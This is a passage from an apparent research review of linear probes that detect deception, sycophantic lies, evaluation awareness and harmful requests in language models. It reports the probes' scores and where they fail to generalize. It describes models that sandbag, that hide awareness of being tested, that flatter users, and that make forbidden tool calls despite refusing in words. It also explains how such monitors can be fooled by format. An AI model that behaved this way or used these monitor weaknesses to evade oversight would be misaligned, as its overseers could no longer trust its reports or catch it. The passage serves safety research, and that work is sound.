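von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built test sets of this kind for Llama-3.3-70B. In one, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In another, the examples in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes the more likely continuation. The table gives AUROC values for ranking true answers as more truthful than false ones.

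| Training data of the probe | Truth goes against likelihood | Truth goes against the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instructed facts | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues' follow-up question | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat form | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

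Eight of nine probes taken or adapted from earlier work scored between 0.03 and 0.39 when the truth conflicted with the instruction. The ninth scored 0.956 there but 0.000 on a third test, in which a character privately held a false belief. Recognizing that an answer follows an instruction requires comparing it with the request, so instruction-following is not a surface feature in the narrow sense. But it misleads a probe in the same way a surface feature does, so matching two datasets for layout and length is not enough to rule out such errors.

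The last row shows the remedy that von Klinski and colleagues propose. A third of their training examples are forced-opposite questions, in which the system prompt tells the model to always give the wrong answer. The researchers supply both a true and a false answer and label each by whether it is true. Truth conflicts with obedience and likelihood in these examples but mostly coincides with them in the rest. This gives logistic regression enough exceptions to separate the features, although the training set does not balance them exactly.

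Perfect scores on tests that resemble the added training examples are unsurprising, as the researchers note. A better check used characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, which are not in the probe's training data. The new probe scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The probe trained on statements in chat form, without forced-opposite questions, scored 0.885, and the one trained on Apollo's instructed facts scored 0.438. Other correlates probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on all three special test sets but scored only 0.171 with the characters.

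### Evaluation awareness with format and context crossed

Recognizing a test is relevant to values, though not itself a value, because a model that behaved well only when tested would look safer than it is. It also provides the best-controlled demonstration of the format problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varies a prompt's context (evaluation or ordinary use) independently of its format (benchmark or casual).

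Standard training data contain only two of the four combinations of context and format. The evaluation prompts are benchmark questions, many of them multiple choice, and the deployment prompts are free-form requests from real users, so context and format correlate perfectly. The study fills in the other two combinations by rewriting user requests as benchmark questions and by taking opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

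| Training | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was almost always right on the combinations in its training data and almost always wrong on the other two, as the two-feature model predicts for a reversed correlation. The error on rewritten deployment prompts exceeded 94% at every layer in the detailed results. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language.

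The crossed probe's result counts against the explanation that the probes detect only surface features. Its training data contain both contexts in both formats, so format does not help predict context. If the activations had contained information only about format, this probe could have done no better than guessing, but its error on the rewritten prompts was 7.2%. The activations must contain something else that separates the two contexts, which standard training had failed to isolate.

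The crossed probe may be detecting something other than awareness of a test. Each of the four combinations came from its own source, and the probe was trained and tested on examples from the same sources, so it could have learned to recognize lines from MuTual or the style of the model that rewrote the requests. Holding out a source as well would make the evaluation stricter.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave the same prompts to 32 models and asked each for its own judgment. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491, because it also relied on format. However, they found that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' answers below chance. Steering at several layers also changed results on three tasks, while steering along random directions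 did not. The probe scores could have stayed high because the rewrites left telltale words in place, but that would not explain the steering results.

### The prompt as a source of variance

Many probes for evaluation awareness start from a contrast between a prompt that announces a test and one that describes ordinary use. Many prompts fit each description, but researchers usually pick one pair. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) combines six prompts of each kind into 36 pairs and puts the same task text after each prompt, so any difference between the resulting directions must come from the prompts.

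Two directions built from the same pair on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. That average is well above chance, and 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the pairs, but most of each direction depended on the wording.

Noël also split the variance of the probe scores by source, using four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Much more came from how each model responded to each pair, so that the smallest model ranked first under 11 pairs and the largest under 14. The four models may be much alike because they come from one family, which would lower the share due to the model. The dependence on wording carried over to two other families, although the exact shares did not.

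This dependence can reverse a scientific conclusion. One of Noël's announcements describes a trial monitored by an oversight team. Scores rose with model size (correlation 0.94) when this announcement was contrasted with an agent in the middle of a live task, but fell (correlation −0.82) when it was contrasted with a private everyday chat. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of tests, and the 36 pairs reproduce both answers. Noël estimates that a sound comparison between models needs about nine pairs, and finds that adding test questions barely helps.

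The usual test data are also easy to separate by surface features. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the 400 questions Noël used. Noël also rebuilt one earlier study's directions after randomly swapping which member of each contrast pair counted as positive, which removes their meaning. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as distance from 0.5 at the best layer.

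Deception probes depend on their prompts to a similar degree. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the conference version of their study of 2,000 probes, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of instructions explained 71.0% of the variation in performance, almost the same as on the smaller Gemma model. The instructions that worked best often matched the target in meaning, which supports their view that the probes capture intent. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on pressured lies about known facts from 0.374 to 0.697, and instructions about concealment raised it on sandbagging from 0.518 to 0.657.

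Such matches are hard to explain by layout alone. But Natarajan and colleagues picked the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results, which favors lucky choices. Their best probe selected on separate validation data raised the average across ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721, versus 0.797 for the choices made afterwards.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested contrast directions against a model's own signal instead of where its prompts came from. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognizes an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then used directions from the original model to predict, before the trained model began to reason, whether it would write the symbol. Three published directions and one of their own had median AUROCs of 0.45 to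 0.56 across four benchmarks.

One of the published directions scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but 0.44 to 0.49 on the other three benchmarks. BBH prompts in this experiment began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The confidence intervals for this direction's scores below 0.5 all include 0.5, so those scores are not evidence of a reversed correlate. A probe trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test did somewhat better, with a median of 0.661.

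The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench. It correlated with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42) but not with its remarks about an evaluator's intentions (−0.09). A direction for being evaluated could therefore fail to predict the symbol because the symbol mostly marks exam questions. Still, adding the direction that had scored 0.931 on BBH to the activations raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, so the direction has some connection to the behavior even where it fails to predict it.

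### Datasets as formats

A probe can also pick up on which dataset an example came from, just as it can pick up on the example's format. Research on malicious inputs, such as requests for harmful help or instructions planted to hijack an agent, provides enough datasets to measure this effect. The probes in this research classify the input rather than the model's response, so they provide only indirect evidence about harmful compliance.

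Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets, several of them entirely malicious or entirely benign. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test data both included examples from every dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A classifier using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features, also identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

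Between 28% and 44% of the most important of these features lost much of their weight or changed sign when Fomin removed a single dataset from training. A later paper Fomin co-authored notes that the original study did not find that these features caused the gap, although the result looks like direct evidence of shortcuts. Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap either, because it was 12.5 points on five datasets with both classes.

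Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, changed the content of prompts while keeping their form, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes that had correctly classified at least 98% of the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. Paraphrasing the harmless versions in a different form restored most of the accuracy, to between 83% and 100%. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, produced false positives 40% to 80% of the time.

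Wang and colleagues also report that some probes caught almost none of the harmful prompts in unfamiliar datasets, and in one case none. These low detection rates are less informative than they seem, because they were measured at a fixed threshold on prompts that were all harmful, so a shift in the probes' scores alone could produce them. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because they isolate what the probe responds to.

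David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, held out one dataset at a time in tests on three newer sets of activations, from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They ranked each held-out dataset's malicious prompts against a common pool of benign ones. On Llama, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.98, but recall at a 1% false positive rate ranged from 4.9% to 77.7%, averaging 31%.

They then added a short request to classify the input at the end of every prompt and read the activation there. On Gemma, the directions from different attack sources had been nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. With the added request, the average cosine rose to 0.90. A direction computed without data from a given source now separated that source's attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74.

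The added text was the same for malicious and benign prompts, so it could not reveal the label. In the two-feature model, a common ending probably reduces b, the strength of the format feature, which makes the shared signal easier to detect. Asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" improved the AUROC about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". On Llama and Qwen, the corresponding directions transferred at 0.93 and 0.96 without any added text. Features specific to each dataset cannot explain scores that high, but vocabulary common to many attack datasets might. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

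### Fine-tuned lie detectors

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that avoid two possible causes of these failures, the simplicity of linear probes and training on text that the model did not write. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples in 12 settings where models contradicted their own earlier answers, denied abilities or gave false reasons for a choice, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. Fine-tuning changes how the model processes the transcript, so these detectors are not linear probes on fixed activations.

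The detectors improved from an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data. On other kinds they reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same models whether they had lied. Training on more kinds of lie together did not help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which suggests that the detectors learned an easy cue in each setting. Making the detectors more flexible and training them on the models' own lies was therefore not enough to make them general.

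The labels may be responsible for part of the gap. About a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with access to the correct answers. A model playing a spokesperson also may not be lying in the same sense as one that hides an ability, so the examples may not share a feature that a detector could learn. Larger models found many of the lies without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, so the transcripts often contained enough information for a more general judgment.

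Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies did. For example, detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, while detectors trained on a model's denial of an ability involving ASCII text did transfer to deliberately weak chess play. But the ASCII and chess settings have more in common than wording, because in both the model pretends to be less capable than it is. A feature that is active when the model hides its abilities, but not when it tells other kinds of lies, would also explain the transfer between them.

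## The case for several partly shared features

A model might have one feature that is active when it hides an ability, another that is active when it flatters a user, and a weaker one that is active in both cases. Ying and colleagues' truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is a version of this view in which general and specific directions for truth coexist.

If a model represents a behavior with several partly shared features, probes can transfer broadly in some cases and fail sharply in others. The model may have a general direction even when transfer fails, because the probe may have missed it, and it may also have specific directions when transfer succeeds.

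### Which kinds of truth transfer

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 1,200 each of definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements (such as "Peter Pan can fly"). For the fifth type, ethical judgments, they took 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, Llama-3.3-70B answered a science question, then saw it again from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its first answer for the user's, that counted as a lie. In the honest cases, the user preferred the model's first answer. Because the model agrees with the user in both cases, a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement. In the other set, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt asks for statements from a dishonest person. A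 true statement then violates what the user expects, so they count it as the lie.

Probes trained on any of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four (the AUROC from definitional to empirical statements, for example, was 0.99), but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. However, a single probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists which the separate probes had not captured.

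However, a pooled probe can succeed without any common feature. Suppose four kinds of lie each have their own direction, all at right angles, and each kind is 6 standard deviations from honest statements along its direction. A probe that sums the four directions would separate every kind from honest statements by 6/√4 = 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. The same probe would score 0.5 on a fifth kind of lie whose direction is at right angles to the other four. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones. A sharper test would train the pooled probe without one kind of lie and then score it on that kind.

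### Sycophancy and post-training

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the truth types and tested them on sycophantic lies, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

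Ying and colleagues propose this as a possible reason why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The evidence is a correlation, and the change in geometry could as easily be a by-product of whatever makes the models sycophantic. For monitoring, it matters more that further training can change how much two behaviors share, so a transfer score measured before that training may no longer hold.

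### What remains after erasure

Removing directions gives better evidence that several coexist. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, projected its direction out of the activations and trained another, repeating this until they had five orthogonal general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed all five, along with directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, and trained probes on each dataset alone. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

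In a second experiment, they erased everything that a linear classifier could use to predict one type of truth, then retrained probes on the remaining types. The retrained probes still classified their own data perfectly, but they transferred to some types and failed on others, depending on which type had been erased. If a single feature carried all five types, the erasure should have made every probe fail.

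These results are strong evidence against a single feature but weaker evidence against surface correlates. Gemini wrote the false statements by negating true ones, with varied wording. If it tended to phrase false fictional claims in a certain way, a direction that detected that phrasing would look just like a direction specific to fictional truth.

Steering could in principle test whether a direction captures only a quirk of wording, since such a direction should have little influence on which answer a model prefers. On Llama-8B, Ying and colleagues measured how steering with different directions changed the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average (an increase of about 5% in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (a decrease of about 7%). Both effects are small,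 unlike the large changes in behavior that Luikham obtained with directions for fabrication.

The test also favored most of the specific directions, because both they and the questions came from factual data. The specific direction for sycophancy did more harm than the general one. So the finding that specific directions steer better holds for directions that match the task, and a test on sycophantic replies might well produce a different ranking.

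### From similarity to AUROC

If transfer depends on how much two directions share, a measure of their similarity should predict it. The ordinary cosine does this poorly because it gives all 8,192 dimensions equal weight, although the activations vary mainly along fewer than 200 of them. Ying and colleagues use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

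Here w_A is the direction of the source-trained probe, w_B is the direction of a probe trained on the target data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, so the expression is the correlation between those scores. Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on this similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, R² was at least 0.957.

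A simple case shows why the two are connected. Suppose that both classes in the target have normally distributed activations with the same covariance. Rescale the activations so that this covariance becomes the identity matrix, which means that scores along any unit direction have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Let d be the distance between the class means. The best probe points along the line between the means. A source-trained probe whose direction has a cosine of c with that line separates the means by only d·c, so

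AUROC = Φ(d·c/√2)

The c in this formula uses the covariance within each class. Ying and colleagues use the covariance of the whole target set, which also depends on the distance between the classes. For classes of equal size, the similarity they compute is c·√(4 + d²)/√(4 + d²c²). The table gives both similarities for d = 3.

| Similarity c, within classes | Similarity with the full covariance | AUROC |
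|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | −0.72 | 0.14 |

AUROC is almost a linear function of the values in the middle column, as in the real data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives a fuller derivation, which shows that both quantities are S-shaped functions of d·c and that their curves nearly match. The linear relationship should fail when the classes are very unequal in size or poorly separated, or when the target's direction is a plain difference of means.

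The formula also implies that partly shared features will look like a single shared feature when the target's classes are far apart. If d is 6 instead of 3, a similarity of 0.5 is enough for an AUROC of 0.98. Transfer then looks nearly perfect, even though only a quarter of the source-trained direction's squared length lies along the best direction for the target.

The close fit is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because computing the similarity requires a probe trained on the target. If that probe is nearly perfect, its scores nearly match the labels, so their correlation with the source-trained probe's scores is just another measure of how well the source-trained probe works. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on its own transfer matrix for Llama-3.3-70B. The Mahalanobis similarity gave an R² of 0.82 and the ordinary cosine 0.19,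 but the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels gave 0.93. A single underlying feature mixed with varying amounts of noise would produce a similar fit.

### Matching probes to kinds of deception

If specific directions matter, a probe built for one kind of deception should detect that kind better than a general probe. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with pairs of instructions for 16 kinds from a taxonomy of human deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. Their best single probe raised average AUROC by 0.032, about 30% of the 0.108 gained by choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results.

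Tests on synthetic data in the conference version suggest that the larger gain is not just the result of lucky selection, and that it can be achieved if the kind of deception is known in advance. Developers building a monitor for an agent will often not know this.

The correlations between the probes' scores may be more informative than the gains. They are closely related to the Mahalanobis similarity, computed here over all the evaluation data. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies were highly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.97. Bluffing, concealment and outright lies formed a looser group, at 0.52 to 0.90. Counterfeiting formed its own group, and the control probes, built from harmless behavior such as joking, grouped together. The sixteen labels for deception thus reduce to about four groups, rather than to one feature or sixteen.

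In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) looked for a general direction in Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on answers to factual questions, given under honest or deceptive instructions, reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. They did much worse when the style changed to pirate talk, sarcasm or Shakespearean English, among others, with an average over eight styles of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983.

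The larger model therefore still contained the signal. Its first probe had relied on something that happened to correlate with deception in plain prose, and more varied training data corrected this. The recovery is consistent with the spectrum hypothesis, but it is equally consistent with there being a single feature obscured by style, because the kind of deception stayed the same throughout.

Kumar's tests across kinds of deception are more relevant. Before running them, he set 0.90 as the minimum AUROC that a single direction should reach in any other domain, and the probes fell short. Refitting the source-trained probe at the layer that worked best for the target made transfer slightly worse on the two largest models, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failure.

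His other argument against a single direction is weaker. A probe restricted to the first principal component of the activations scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while one that used five components scored above 0.90. But the first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, which need not be the direction of deception, and a linear probe on five components still scores every activation along one direction. The labels are also a problem because in 29% to 41% of the cases labeled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. A probe could score well on those cases only by detecting the instruction.

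### Isolating the part that transfers

Yoo and Skapars searched for principal components that transfer, and their results show that the shared part is hard to find without labels from the target. With such labels, a handful of components from role-play data nearly matched target-trained probes. They also tried choosing components by rule. Choosing those with the most variance worked only for the easiest target, the trader's denial under follow-up questioning. Choosing those that the source-trained probe weighted most heavily did no better than using all the activations. Even the components that mattered most to a target-trained probe failed on sandbagging, where the AUROC fell below 0.5 once the weights came from role-play.

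Using a language model to judge the components worked better. For each of 100 components, Yoo and Skapars showed the model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples, then had it describe the contrast and rate how widely that contrast would apply. A probe on the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trader's report, 78% of the gain from choosing components with target labels. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, 25% of the corresponding gain. The judge saw no target data, so some of what transfers can be recognized from the source data alone.

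However, the selected components are only weak evidence that different kinds of deception share features. The searches for the three targets selected 13, 7 and 14 components, and five components appeared in more than one set. If each set had been drawn at random from the 100 components, about 3.5 would be expected to appear in more than one, so the observed overlap is little more than chance. Several components may have been nearly equivalent at each step of the search, which would hide real sharing.

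Researchers can also restrict a probe to dimensions chosen before looking at any deception dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions in the role of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages differed most. The probe's only inputs were an activation's positions along those three directions. With three weights instead of thousands, the probe is much less able to fit the quirks of one dataset.

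They tested this on five deception and five sycophancy datasets, using a separate set of characters for sycophancy. Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, but probes did somewhat worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The deception datasets did not split this way. Directions built from both sets of characters combined also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

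Two clusters within one behavior are what we would expect if features were partly shared. But the test sets were small, with only 22 examples in the smallest. With 11 in each class, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.13, so individual entries in the matrix can be far off. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct states of the model or how they built the directions.

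### Knowledge and persona directions

Al Zami and colleagues repeated the persona method on Llama-3.3-70B and three other models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, using lies the models wrote themselves. Probes trained on one of Llama's datasets averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. A probe on the three directions from Mahadik and Skapars' characters did worse, at 0.639. Much of the shortfall came from one dataset, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer. Mahadik and Skapars' characters lie by controlling what they disclose, not by pretending to be ignorant.

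Al Zami and colleagues therefore added ten characters, four who falsely deny knowledge and six honest counterparts. The difference between the average deceptive and average honest character, used as a probe without further training, now scored 0.916. The same method beat single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma but failed on Qwen, where it scored 0.453 against their 0.559. When the hazardous questions were left out, the best score on Llama, 0.936, came from a direction based on sycophantic characters, none of whom were liars. What these directions have in common may be broader than deception.

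The gain on the hazardous questions depended on wording. A direction built from the ten new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest replies that denied knowledge. To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that used the same sentence, such as "I do not know the answer."

They also built a second direction, this one for what the model knows. They took 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations. The table compares the two directions with random ones on identically worded replies, except for Gemma, where only the opening sentence was identical.

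| Model | Lies and honest denials | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 and 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 494 and 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 and 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 and 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The upper limit is the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. The knowledge direction exceeds this limit on Llama and Mistral and barely exceeds it on Qwen, while the persona direction is never more than 0.005 above it. This suggests that a lie about knowledge has at least two separable parts, the manner of the denial and the fact that the model knows the answer. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a difference in topic could explain some of the knowledge direction's success.

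Adding the two directions did not clearly improve the average over Llama's five datasets (0.906, against 0.899 for the persona direction alone). At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, the sum caught 38% of lies, while the persona direction alone caught 47%. Separating the parts of a lie has therefore been more useful for explaining why probes fail than for building better ones.

### What would count against this view

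Some mix of general and specific directions can account for almost any transfer matrix, so transfer scores alone cannot refute the loose version of the hypothesis. Ying and colleagues fitted a more exact version, which assigns a capacity to every group of domains that might share directions. The fitted model put most of the capacity in groups of three to six domains. But ten domains can form 1,023 groups, so the model is flexible enough to fit many different results.

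The exact version rules out only transfer scores below 0.5, because its capacities cannot be negative. The score of about 0.28 from expectation-inverted lies to ordinary statements contradicts it, as would any direction that changes sign when the model takes on another persona. Ying and colleagues' looser hypothesis can still hold if shared directions may also be reversed, but then it rules out even less.

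A stricter prediction concerns pooled training. Suppose that every kind of lie has a direction made up of a common part and a specific part, that the specific parts are all at right angles, and that the common part accounts for a share p of each direction's squared length. A probe that averages the directions for k kinds has, with the direction for a new kind, a cosine of

c = p/√(p + (1 − p)/k)

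With p = 0.3 and d = 3, training on one kind gives an AUROC of 0.74 on a new kind, and training on five gives 0.83. Adding more kinds raises the score toward a limit of 0.88, well below the 0.98 of a probe trained on the target kind. The score should climb to 0.98 if there were one underlying feature and the parts specific to each kind were only accidents of its dataset, and it should stay at 0.5 if the kinds shared nothing. The same test could compare directions for harm in chats and in tool calls.

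The available results are mixed. In Al Zami and colleagues' data, the average AUROC on a dataset left out of training rose from 0.732 with one training dataset to 0.850 with five, the kind of partial gain the formula describes. But when they pooled ten families of role-play questions to build a persona direction, it scored 0.881, below the 0.911 of the best single family. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors did not benefit from more varied training lies either. None of these experiments adds kinds of lie one at a time, so they cannot show where the curve levels off.

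The strongest evidence for a single feature would be a direction that is chosen without any data from the target and matches target-trained probes on every new kind of lie. von Klinski and colleagues' probe with forced-opposite questions comes closest. On Llama and two Gemma models, it was the only probe that never fell below 0.900 in either of their tests with characters. However, an earlier probe reached 1.000 in one case where it scored 0.964, and all of these tests concern whether an answer is true, not whether an agent hides an action. Matching target-trained probes would also not be enough by itself, because a half-shared direction can score perfectly when the signal in the target is strong. Researchers would have to erase the direction and retrain probes on each kind of lie. If the retrained probes did no better than chance, there would be nothing left for directions specific to one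 kind of lie to explain.

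## What happens to a chat-trained direction when tools are added

Harmful requests allow a cleaner test of transfer from chats to agents than lies do, because researchers can keep the request fixed and change only the setting. For example, they can give a model the same request for help with a fraud once as an ordinary chat message and once with a list of tools it could use to commit the fraud. If a direction fitted to the chats ranks requests less accurately when tools are present, a change of topic cannot be the reason.

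Refusal itself transfers poorly from chat to tool use. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests in regulated fields such as pharmacy and finance. All six sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in words, and 219 such cases remained when the system prompt told the models to check authorization first. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counted only requests that a model had already refused in chat. When the models had tools, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of these requests led to an unsafe call.

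The gap is smaller when the tools only help a model examine an image. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), failures to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across 11 models, for example from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to about as many failures as a working one, so the effect does not depend on what the tool finds.

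### From 0.927 to 0.740

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a dataset of tool-use scenarios. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each into a harmless request with the same scenario and tools, and checked the results by hand. They used 280 of the pairs to fit directions and the other 120 to test them. The chat input held the model's default system prompt and the request. The agent input added a role description, instructions for calling tools, and the tool specifications. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last input token, just before the model starts to answer.

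Switching from chat to agent inputs cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 58% to 3%. The chat-trained direction had an AUROC of 0.927 on chat inputs and 0.740 on agent inputs, while a direction trained on agent inputs reached 0.834 on agent inputs. The chat-trained direction therefore kept 72% of the agent-trained direction's gain over chance. Of the 0.187 drop, 0.093 would remain even with the agent-trained direction, and the other 0.094 comes from using the chat-trained direction instead.

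### Tool specifications and their format

Pan and colleagues kept the chat-trained direction fixed and changed the input in steps to find out which part of the agent input was responsible. The table gives the AUROC on three models. The first four rows add components to the input one at a time.

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
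| Plus tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Plus tool specifications in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full agent input, specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full agent input, JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chat padded to the agent input's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The tool specifications caused the largest drop on every model. They account for 0.099 of the average 0.136 drop from plain chat to the full agent input, a little under three-quarters. Pan and colleagues attribute the whole 0.136 to the specifications, but it includes the effects of the other two components. Length had little effect on Llama, where padding the chat with harmless role descriptions caused a drop of 0.011. On Qwen, the same padding caused a drop of 0.034, or 30% of that model's total.

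The layout of the specifications matters much more than their meaning. The plain-text version dropped the JSON syntax, nesting and type declarations but kept the tools' names, purposes and arguments. It returned the AUROC to about its level before the specifications were added. Replacing the words in the JSON with pronounceable nonsense raised the AUROC slightly on two models and lowered it slightly on Qwen. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate this layout with taking action. These comparisons all use the chat-trained direction, so they cannot show how much of the harm signal the JSON removes and how much it moves to other directions.

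The format also affects behavior. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard in which the model reads a plain-text description of the tools, judges whether the request is safe, and only then sees the tools in JSON. Averaged over four models, the refusal rate on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. When the judging step also used JSON, the rate rose only to 45.0%, so roughly half of the gain came from the extra step and half from the format. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, refusing more often with JSON (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%).

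### Steering against the schema

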